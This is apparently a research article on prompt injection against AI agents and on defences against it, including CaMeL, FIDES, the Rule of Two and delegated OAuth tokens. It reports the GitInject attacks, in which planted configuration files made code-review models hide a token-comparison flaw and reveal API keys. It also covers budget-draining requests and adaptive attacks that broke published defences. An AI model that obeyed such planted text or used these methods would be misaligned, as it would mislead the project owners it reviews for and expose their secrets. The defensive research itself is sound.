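The location of the planted text made the biggest difference. Coding agents look in the repository for a file, such as `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` or `GEMINI.md`, where the project's owners describe their conventions. Before an agent reviews a pull request, the workflow copies the proposed version of the project onto the machine, including any such file that the contributor has added or changed. The agent loads this file as instructions from its operator, so a stranger can write the rules for the review of their own code.

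In one attack, the pull request added a security module that compared secret tokens with an ordinary equality check. Such a check can take slightly longer when more of the characters match, which lets an attacker work out the secret piece by piece. The same pull request added a `CLAUDE.md` with a claim that another team reviewed these comparisons and an instruction not to flag them. Claude found the flaw when the file was absent, but when it was present, Claude followed the instruction and reported only minor issues.

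The table shows how many of the attacks tried on each model succeeded. It leaves out an attack on the project's budget, described below.

| Model | Text in a pull request or issue | Configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
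| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every instruction planted in the text of a pull request or issue, but seven obeyed the instructions in both configuration files. The wording doesn't explain the gap. An instruction to reveal Google's API key failed on all three Gemini models when it was in a pull request's description, but succeeded on all three, five times out of five, when it was in `GEMINI.md`. The researchers also had a model reword two attacks ten times each and tested the 20 new versions on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them worked from the configuration file, and none worked from the pull request's text.

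Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest models tested from Anthropic and OpenAI, resisted both attacks. This suggests that training can help even when the surrounding software gives planted text the operator's authority. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model in the test, followed the planted instructions in both files, and two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend.

The budget attack worked on all four agents, including Opus 4.7. The attacker opens a pull request with the longest description GitHub allows and asks the agent for an equally long answer. The project's owner pays up to $1.11 for the review. A model trained to spot suspicious commands may miss this attack, because the attacker only asks for more of the work the agent was already doing.

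Isbarov and colleagues repeated two of the Claude attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face, which also host code. The configuration-file versions succeeded every time. Token theft through the pull request's text worked in all five runs on Hugging Face but failed in all five on GitHub and GitLab. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate a contributor's text from its operator's instructions, but they did not confirm this.

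### What simulators miss

The researchers also ran a set of these attacks in three simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, and compared the results with live runs. Of 69 matched cases, 14 succeeded in the live runs. AgentDojo predicted 4 of these successes and missed the other 10 (71.4%). It also predicted success for 8 of the 55 attacks that failed live. InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14 successes.

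Many of the misses occurred because the standard step that copies a project onto GitHub's machines also saves an access token in a file there. When an agent follows an instruction to read that file, it finds the token on a real machine but not in the simulator, which then records a failed attack. The false alarms arose because the simulators don't reproduce the way the real machines hide some secrets and block some network connections.

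The 71.4% figure applies to ten tasks that the researchers wrote, six of which depend on features that only a live machine has. The researchers note that the three simulators were not designed for this purpose. The result still supports testing an agent in the environment where it will run. InjecAgent and ToolEmu matched the real outcome in 79.7% of cases, more often than AgentDojo, only because they predicted that every attack would fail and most did.

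### Countermeasures and what they cost

GitInject also tested controls in the workflow, outside the model, by running nine pull-request attacks and five legitimate review tasks under each setup.

| Setup | Legitimate tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't save the GitHub token on the machine | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools, including shell commands | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
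| Delete Markdown files before the review | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| No saved token, restricted tools and no Markdown | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| All of those, and trusted authors only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

A one-line setting stops GitHub's copying step from saving the token. It had no downside in these tests, so Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every project, with or without an agent. The trusted-author rule stopped all nine attacks because it keeps the agent from reviewing outsiders' code, and all nine came from outsiders. Removing the agent's permission to merge stops it from adding bad code by itself, but a person who relies on its review will still get a misleading one.

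The researchers recommend combining the first three measures for projects that automatically review outside contributions. This still leaves the budget attack and pull requests whose descriptions persuade the reviewer to approve a flaw. Deleting Markdown files also removes legitimate documentation and may not block every route for planted instructions. For instance, Gemini's command-line agent can load custom commands from another file type, which the researchers did not test.

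With five legitimate tasks, one failure costs 20 percentage points, so the utility figures are rough. The clean results in the model table are also weaker than they look. When an attack fails in all $n$ runs, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for an uncertain proportion, is

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2}, \quad z \approx 1.96.$$

For $n = 5$ this limit is 43.4%, so a model that resisted an attack in all five runs might still follow it in four runs out of ten. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 380 runs without a successful attack. The results also come from particular versions of the models and workflows. The researchers told the providers about the flaws, and the providers may since have fixed them. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released newer models.

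### Defences in and around the model

Developers have three main ways to make a model itself harder to redirect, or to catch it when it goes wrong.

An *instruction hierarchy* trains the model to rank instructions by source, with a developer's rules first, a user's request second and text returned by a tool last. Modern models rank developers above users very reliably. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05% of the time when a user tried to override higher-priority instructions and 3.77% of the time when the attack came through a tool. The ranking also depends on the surrounding software labelling each text correctly. In GitInject, models that had refused a request in a pull request followed it when it was in a configuration file, because the software had given a stranger's text the operator's rank.

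Marking changes the prompt without changing the model's training. *Spotlighting* puts special markers around text to separate trusted from untrusted content. *Prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to remind the model of its task.

Detectors are separate programs, often language models, that look for attacks in incoming text or for dangerous actions the agent is about to take. OpenAI describes its own as a useful but not foolproof first layer. In the Opus 4.6 test, safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*, veganmosfet (2026) got the newer Opus 5 to run untrusted code in 6 of 10 trials, and the safety classifier allowed it.

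Developers of defences against planted instructions have often reported attack success rates near zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that those rates were misleading, because most defence papers had tested only old attacks or automated ones not adapted to the defence. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed attacks for each of 12 published defences. Some of these defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting harmful answers.

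In each round of the researchers' automated attacks, a program proposes planted texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the best texts to write the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrites the texts, and in another, the attacking model also learns from its scores. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the 12 defences failed over 90% of the time.

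AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a success rate as low as 1% against spotlighting and sandwiching, but the adaptive search raised it above 95% for both. People also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. One attack that beat sandwiching presented the harmful action as an access check that the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this attack because the harmful action appears to be part of carrying out that request.

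Training against known attacks did not solve the problem either. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, and none held up against a strong adaptive attacker. Three of the 12 used this kind of training: StruQ and Meta's SecAlign, which target prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers, which mainly targets users who seek harmful answers. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, successes against SecAlign rose more steeply after several thousand attempts, possibly because participants had found a working method and started reusing it.

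Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how hard it would be to break. They would count a defence as broken even if it forced an attacker to send several thousand emails instead of one, though such a defence might still protect a small shop.

### Whether better models will be enough

The case for relying on better models has strengthened since that study. GPT-Red's success rate fell about 18-fold between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and the outside Gray Swan test also showed a large improvement. OpenAI now trains its models against an automated attacker that keeps looking for new weaknesses, which partly addresses Nasr and colleagues' complaint about fixed attacks. With a 0.21% success rate, an attacker would need about 480 tries on average to succeed once, and an operator has a reasonable chance of noticing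 hundreds of strange emails.

Sceptics want a guarantee, which David C doubts developers can ever give. In August 2025, Willison quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." The later results from GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1 don't refute Schneier, because both models still fail against some known attacks and people will invent others. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance, which could easily be chance ($r = -0.31$, $p = 0.3$). The developer's training seemed to matter more. Operators therefore can't expect greater capability alone to fix the problem, and those who switch to a cheaper or more capable model from another company may lose protection without noticing.

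How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. If an issue labeller fails once in 500 attacks, somebody has to correct a label. If the refund pipeline fails at the same rate, an attacker can automate 500 emails to try to get a £400 payment. At 0.21% per try, the formula gives about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. The true figure could be well above or below that because the tries aren't independent, but few shops would accept the risk when anyone with an email account can attempt the attack.

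The current evidence supports using the most resistant model available and assuming that it will sometimes fail. Dziemian and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and call for designs that keep untrusted text away from an agent's decisions. Some such protections are simple. For example, if a workflow never saves its GitHub token on the machine, an agent that follows a planted instruction to read the token from a file won't find it.

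## Keeping untrusted data out of decisions

Some defences use the software around a model to limit the harm it can do when an attacker fools it. The simplest are rules about which abilities one agent may combine. More elaborate designs let a model read untrusted text but keep that text from influencing what the agent does next.

### Two rules of thumb

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker can easily get an agent with all three to find the private data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Ways to send information out can be hard to spot, since an agent that can load an image from a web address or show a user a link can hide stolen data in the address. Willison distrusts products that promise to catch 95% of attacks,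 because that rate is considered a failure in web security.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the warning from theft to harmful actions. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy input.
- B: the agent can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change something or communicate with the outside.

Meta advises that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should do at most two of these three things in one session, meaning one continuous context: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs to do all three should run only with a person's approval or some other reliable check.

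In the refund pipeline, the trifecta covers only some of the risks. The account agent reads private records and the notifier writes to customers, so planted text might cause the pipeline to send one customer's address to another. But the desk fraud doesn't involve stealing data, because the attacker only wants £400. The Rule of Two does cover the fraud, since the payment provider is a sensitive system and a refund changes state.

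Applying the rule to one agent at a time can mislead a developer. Each agent has its own context and appears to comply, since the triage agent can't open records or move money and the payments agent never sees an email. But the false claim about finance can still travel from the email to the payment. Meta describes the aim as stopping an attack from completing the path from A through B to C, so the shop has to count the properties across the whole pipeline, which has all three.

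None of them is easy to give up. Any customer may ask for a refund, the shop can't judge the request without its order records, and the system exists to pay refunds. The shop therefore needs either an employee to approve each refund or a reliable automatic check. Meta concedes that the rule will be hard to apply to background processes, where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. It also says that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, so it wouldn't stop a refund that the agent paid because it misread the policy.

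### One model reads, another acts

In April 2023 Willison proposed building the separation into the agent by using two models. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. A *privileged* model receives the instructions but never untrusted text, makes the plan and can use tools. A *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, passes values between them.

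Suppose a user asks an agent to send a document to the address given in an email:

1. The privileged model asks for the address in the email.
2. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address, which the orchestrator stores under a name such as `$VAR1`.
3. The privileged model sees only the name and asks to send the document to `$VAR1`.
4. The orchestrator replaces the name with the stored address and calls the email tool.

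If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. But the attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, and the privileged model will send the document there without seeing the address. The design protects *control flow* (the choice and order of actions) but not *data flow* (the values those actions use).

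### CaMeL: a program with a record of where values came from

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, adds protection for data flow. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works and extends it. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model.

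The interpreter records each value's *sources* (where it came from) and *readers* (the people who may see it). Before each tool call, a policy checks the inputs and these records, then allows or denies the call. One policy lets the agent change a password only if the new password came from a trusted source.

Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a program that reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address from the messages, and sends Bob a note about a meeting. If an attacker has posted a false address for Bob in the channel, the program still takes the same three steps. But the interpreter records that the address came from the channel, and a policy that requires a trusted recipient stops the note.

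That policy would also stop the note if the address were genuine, because it checks where a value came from, not whether it is correct. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 97 ordinary tasks of the AgentDojo benchmark. Their counts imply that CaMeL completed 49 tasks and blocked 26, even though there were no attacks. In the other 22, the program didn't do what the user wanted, and a stronger model would probably write better programs. CaMeL blocked 10 of the 21 Slack messaging tasks and 8 of the 16 banking tasks, but only 1 of the 20 travel tasks. The experiment had no undefended agent for comparison, so it doesn't show how many tasks the agent would have completed without the defence.

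*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, notes that CaMeL depends on a trusted request and correctly written policies. Information may also leak through side channels, such as the timing of actions, or through a series of transfers that the policies allow individually.

### FIDES: labels and how they join

Microsoft's FIDES applies information-flow control, an older idea from computer security in which software labels data and checks the labels before the data can have an effect. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A confidentiality label lists the people who may read it.

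When an agent derives a value $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the new value gets the *join* of their labels:

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

For integrity, $T \sqcup T = T$ but $T \sqcup U = U$, so one untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted. For confidentiality, the join keeps only the readers that both lists share:

$$\{A, B, C\} \sqcup \{B, C, D\} = \{B, C\}$$

A summary of two documents can therefore go only to people who may read both.

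Before a tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. One basic policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if both the decision to act and the inputs are trusted. Another allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. Developers can require either policy or both.

Like the scanner TaintAWI, FIDES assumes that anything in a model's context may have influenced its answer, so it gives the answer the join of all the labels in that context. An agent that reads one stranger's email would then be untrusted for the rest of its run and unable to pay anyone. To avoid this, FIDES stores a tool result in a variable whenever reading it would worsen the label of the planning model's context. The planning model can still open the variable, but the policies then treat its later decisions as untrusted. In CaMeL, the program is complete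 before any tool returns a result, so the planning model has no such choice.

FIDES also lets the planning model query a quarantined model about the hidden text, with answers limited to yes or no, or to a fixed list. Each answer's label records this limit, and a policy may let the answer guide an action because it carries so little information. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The planning model receives only "yes". A second query puts the date and participants into a variable, and the calendar tool receives them without the planning model reading the email.

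### What the labels stopped and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using attacks written by someone who knew which tools the agent had. They compared FIDES with a basic agent that reads every tool result directly, and ran both with and without policy checks. The last four columns show the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
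|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The paper emphasizes that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner, but both of those agents have policy checks. Average completion across the four environments falls from about 84% with the undefended agent to 50% with FIDES. Some of that loss depended on how well the model handled variables. With OpenAI's o1, which handled them better, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other tasks failed because the policy worked as intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker would want.

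The zeros are stronger evidence than a low attack success rate, because the final check is code and an attacker can't get past it with better wording. They still depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked every field that an AgentDojo attack uses as untrusted, but a real operator has to work out which fields an outsider can write. The zeros also leave out some successes that AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded, including three against FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues inspected such cases and excluded those where the policy had blocked the action or permitted it, and those where the attack changed only the wording of a text, which an operator might care about.

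*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the utility loss from designs like CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30%, less than the GPT-4o averages imply. It also argues that the usual comparison is unfair because companies rarely let an undefended agent take consequential actions freely, and products such as GitHub Copilot ask a person first. The researchers therefore counted the tasks that each agent completed without approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, a basic agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks on its own. FIDES, which had to ask only when an action broke a policy, completed 50.1%.

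The paper's own design, PRUDENTIA, reached 59.1%. It keeps FIDES's checks but gives the planning model the labels and policies, so that the model can look for a plan that complies. It can also ask a person to vouch for a piece of text. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, one confirmation replaces ten approvals. When an event starts the agent at night, there may be nobody to give even that confirmation, so the share of tasks completed without approvals matters most for unattended work. Without approvals, the best agent in this test left about four tasks in ten unfinished, though newer models may do better.

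On tasks that don't depend on outside text, an agent can be protected without needing approvals or completing fewer tasks. Kolluri and colleagues also used WASP, a benchmark in which an agent browses simulated Reddit and GitLab sites containing planted instructions. The basic agent followed planted instructions in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. PRUDENTIA followed none, needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks, because the planted text no longer distracted the planning model. But the tasks were only to upvote a post or add a comment, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text to choose its next step.

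*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies the separation to a harder task, operating a computer through its screen. The planning model must write the whole program before it sees the screen, with branches for whatever might appear. These programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 for CaMeL's AgentDojo programs. Of 109 tasks that an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the protected version completed 57% within five attempts, but only 28% on the first. An unattended agent would need a way to recognise the successful attempt, and failed attempts may already have changed something.

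The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it called the planning model at every step with the full history.

### A catalogue of patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend building narrower agents and ensuring that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any consequential action. They list six patterns that apply this principle to different degrees.

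| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Trigger any action on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which the system combines with the others | Get their own document misclassified |
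| Dual model | A model with tools handles untrusted text only by name | Corrupt the values behind the names |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before it reads outside text, as in CaMeL | Corrupt values, unless a policy checks them |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the original request before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the removal |

One of their ten case studies resembles the refund pipeline. A furniture shop's chatbot answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. As a conventional first protection, either customers have to log in or the software has to keep the chatbot from accessing other people's orders. An action selector then compares each message with a list of requests the shop expects and runs the closest match, but it refuses genuine requests that nobody anticipated.

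The refund shop could use the same pattern by having the triage agent return a category, such as "refund" or "delivery question", instead of a summary. A note claiming that finance has approved the desk refund would then not reach the account agent, which would receive only the word "refund". But the account agent would also not see the customer's explanation, which it sometimes needs.

### When an event replaces the user's request

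CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA all treat the user's request as trusted. In an event-driven agent, the event's payload often replaces that request. If CaMeL's privileged model received a customer's email as its request, an attacker could use the email to shape the program. The interpreter would then protect the attacker's plan from interference, and the policies would treat values from the email as if the user had supplied them.

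The trusted starting point has to be a standing workflow definition, which the operator writes before any event arrives. The payload then enters the program only as an untrusted value. For the refund shop, the program might look like this:

```
kind = ask_quarantined(email.body, options=[refund, delivery, other])
if kind == refund:
    orders = find_orders(email.sender)
    order = ask_quarantined(email.body, options=orders)
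    if refund_policy_allows(order):
        pay_refund(order, to=original_payment_method)
```

Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so the shop could label it trusted and use it to find the customer's orders. The quarantined model can choose only from those orders. Its choice remains untrusted under the join rule, so the shop needs a policy that explicitly accepts a choice from this short list. Planted text might make the model choose the desk instead of the lamp, but the program would still refuse to refund the desk, because ordinary code applies the refund policy and the email can't alter it. The attacker can't redirect the money either, since the destination comes from the shop's records.

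Because the same program handles every email, an engineer can review it once. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, could automate part of that review. It translates a program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a tool that examines every possible path through them, to test rules about the complete run before any tool starts. One rule concerns a security agent that handles alerts and can isolate a computer from the network:

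$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{isolate host} \Rightarrow \text{approval requested})$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every possible path". CaMeL's own policies check one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule like this, or one requiring the agent to eventually resolve or escalate every ticket it opens.

The researchers wrote seven such rules for the alert-handling agent and an unsafe plan to break each one. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They chose most of the rules because CaMeL couldn't express them, so the result shows what the extension adds, not how often CaMeL fails in practice. CaMeLoT also rejected a plan that a model wrote for a hurried user who asked it to skip the approval. But the formula only requires the program to request approval. Whether the program waits for a yes depends on the approval tool.

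Even with a standing definition, labels can be lost between components. FIDES attaches labels to messages and tool results, and its formal model also attaches them to stored data. If a tool reads untrusted data and writes a record, the record becomes untrusted. AgentDojo runs one agent for the whole task, so the published results don't show whether labels are kept when one agent hands work to another. In the refund pipeline, the triage agent might put its summary on a queue as plain text. Unless the message also includes the label, it will show the account agent's software only that another agent in the pipeline sent it.

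To keep the label, the shop's code would have to attach it outside the text, for example in the event's metadata, and the receiving code would have to read it before giving anything to a model. The model should not choose the label, since planted text could cause it to write "trusted". The receiving code should treat a message without a label as untrusted, which protects the shop when an old component doesn't add labels.

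Strict joining would then mark every message derived from a customer's email as untrusted, including the final payment request. The shop has to decide where untrusted data may become acceptable for a payment. In the example program, it becomes acceptable when the quarantined model picks an order from the customer's own list. If a developer instead accepts any summary that the triage agent has approved, the attacker's claim will pass the last check even though the labels are propagated correctly.

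### False statements and open-ended tasks

Even correct labels don't show whether a statement is true. Foerster and colleagues demonstrate this with an attack called *branch steering*. A protected agent's program includes an ordinary branch that closes a cookie notice if one appears. The attacker buys an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. The quarantined model reports the location of the button, the program clicks it exactly as planned, and the browser opens the attacker's site.

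The researchers left out CaMeL's policies, partly because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check. They tried two other safeguards. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code stopped the attack in one type of advertisement but not in another. A second model that checked the first model's answers failed against an advertisement with specially altered pixels. It also had trouble telling fake cookie notices from real ones without blocking legitimate tasks.

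Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, measured how many actions agents waste on a false belief when strong outside checks are in place. In their simulated mining settlement, rule-based agents without language models carried out jobs, and a central ledger accepted or refused every action according to the true state of the world. When the researchers gave the agents false testimony, those that trusted the source wasted about 900 actions per run, while those that distrusted it wasted none. The ledger refused all 5,455 attempts that resulted from the falsehood.

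In this simple simulation, the checks prevented every invalid action but did not reduce the other kind of harm, wasted effort. They worked because the ledger held accurate records of the facts they tested. A shop knows when it sold a desk and what the customer paid, but it may not know whether the desk arrived cracked. If the refund policy covers damaged goods, a customer can falsely claim damage in one plain sentence. The quarantined model will correctly report that the customer says the desk is damaged, and that "yes" can trigger a £400 refund. A human clerk could make the same mistake, but an automated system could repeat it hundreds of times in an hour.

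The designs also work poorly when the agent has to read untrusted text to find out what to do next. Costa and colleagues call such tasks *data dependent*, and put 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks in this category, but about 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. Many investigations are data dependent too. An agent that looks into a failed software release may find an error that points to a database, then a database log that points to an expired certificate, and nobody could write every branch of that search in advance.

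FIDES lets such an agent read what it needs, but the agent then loses the right to act. In Tenet's firewall attack, FIDES would let the agent open the poisoned log but then stop it from changing the DNS records. The agent could still send the engineer a diagnosis, which might repeat the attacker's false claim. An operator who wants the agent to make repairs at night without human approval has to list the permitted ones in advance, such as restarting a service or reversing the latest release, and accept that a false log entry could trigger any of them.

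## How authority passes when one agent delegates to another

Delegation means that one principal gives another a task and some authority to carry it out. A principal is a person, agent or service that can hold authority and answer for its use. CaMeL and FIDES control what one agent does with the text it reads. In the refund pipeline, though, the payments agent sends the money without ever seeing the customer's email, so the pipeline's safety also depends on what the agents pass to each other.

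### Task, context and authority

When one agent delegates to another, it passes on a description of the task, some context and the authority to do the work. Any of these can be wrong even when the other two are fine.

Suppose the account agent asks the payments agent to "refund last week's order", but the customer placed two orders that week, one for a desk and one for a lamp. Because the request is too vague, the payments agent refunds the desk instead of the lamp. In the attack with the fake finance note, the task is clear but the context is false. Even if the account agent correctly asks for a £40 refund for the lamp, the payments agent's credential may cover every order the shop has ever taken, which puts far more than £40 at risk.

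An agent that delegates a task sends the task and its context as text in a message. It often passes on no authority, because the receiving agent, such as a payments agent, already holds its own credential and uses it on request. AGNTCY, which promotes its own identity system for agents, criticises this arrangement in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). The paper argues that an agent with a legitimate goal may pursue it by illegitimate means, and that tying authority to the agent instead of the task doesn't prevent this.

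Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, recommend tracking who passed authority to whom separately from where the content came from. A mailbox belongs in both records because an agent needs authority to open it and the messages inside are untrusted. When an agent calls a tool, the system should check both that the agent has the authority and that the content behind the call is allowed to trigger it.

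Delegating a task also requires turning it into a list of permissions. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard by staff of Amazon Web Services, OpenAI, Okta and other companies, calls the task a "mission" and notes that people typically write it in ordinary language. The draft expects a planning step to work out the necessary permissions but leaves the method out of scope. If a model does the planning, an attacker who can change the task's wording may also be able to change the permissions the agent requests.

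### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article about an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. So that it could save these statistics, the engineers let it write to any file in its home directory, which also held the billing records.

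A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could block debugging output to that directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to put a file there. It could block writes to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files and might gain more. The code had been correct when its author wrote it and became wrong when the engineers gave the compiler an extra permission.

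The compiler used both the user's authority and its own, and had no way to specify which applied to which file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy's preferred solution is a *capability*, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user without access to the billing records would have no capability for them, and so could not pass one to the compiler.

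The payments agent has the same problem as the compiler. It can refund any order, and the request specifies which one. The attacker isn't entitled to a refund for the desk, but their email leads the payments agent to pay one. If the payments agent accepts the request because it came from another of the shop's agents, it has checked only who delivered the request. The account agent is a confused deputy too, since it used its right to instruct the payments agent on behalf of someone who had no such right.

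With capabilities, the shop's order system would apply the refund policy and issue a token that can only refund the lamp. The payments agent would have no general credential to use instead. Hardy's point about added permissions also applies, since an agent that answers questions about orders may be harmless until someone connects it to payments and then become a confused deputy.

### Bearer tokens and token exchange

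Online services commonly use OAuth, a family of standards that lets a program access part of an account without the owner's password. An authorisation server issues the program an access token, which the program presents with each request. Many access tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who presents them, like a cinema ticket.

If the account agent forwards its own bearer token to the payments agent, the payments agent gains all the authority in that token, as does anyone who finds the token in a log. Kasselman and colleagues say that tools should not forward the access tokens they receive, and advise against permanent API keys for agents. They also say that the model must never have access to credentials, so that planted text can't cause it to reveal them.

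A service that receives a token can exchange it for a new one instead of forwarding it. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, the service sends the token to the authorisation server and asks for another to use elsewhere. In one example, the new token works at a single backend service and expires after a minute.

The new token can express either impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, the service that receives the token can't distinguish the agent from the person it acts for. Claude Code's scheduled tasks have a similar effect when they put their owner's name on code changes. With delegation, the token names both parties, and a field called `act`, for "actor", can also list earlier actors. When the account agent calls the payments agent, the main contents of its token might be:

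```
{
  "sub": "refund-workflow",
  "aud": "payments-agent",
  "scope": "refund",
  "act": {
    "sub": "account-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "triage-agent" }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` is the party the agents act for, `aud` is the intended recipient, and `scope` is what the token permits. The outer `act` identifies the current actor, and the inner `act` identifies the actor before it.

In the usual OAuth process for delegating access, a person approves the request in a web browser. Kasselman and colleagues describe another process, in which an agent obtains a token on its own behalf. This suits unattended work, but the token describes only the agent's authority. It doesn't identify the person who caused the event, such as a customer who sent an email, or show whether that person was entitled to the result.

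### Binding a token to its holder

A sender-bound token works only for the agent that received it. The authorisation server ties the token to a cryptographic key, and the agent must prove it holds the key whenever it uses the token. A thief who copies the token from a log can't use it without the key.

This binding protects against theft but not against confusion. Gallo (2026) points out in *Proof-of-Continuity* that it proves who is using a token, not whether the use belongs to the request the agent is handling. In the desk fraud, the payments agent pays the wrong refund with its own token and key, so nobody needs to steal either.

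Tokens also can't easily express conditions that change. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose treating a delegation as a contract whose terms the system checks every time the agent acts. For example, an employee could let an agent read their mailbox only while the agent is running inside the company network. An ordinary OAuth token's contents are fixed once the server issues it, and a chain of agents needs several nested tokens. Ibrahim and Li instead keep the delegations in a central graph that the system consults for each decision.

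### Recording a chain and narrowing it

The example token shows that the request passed through the triage agent and then the account agent, but it does not narrow the payments agent's authority. The scope is still "refund", which covers the lamp, the desk and every other order.

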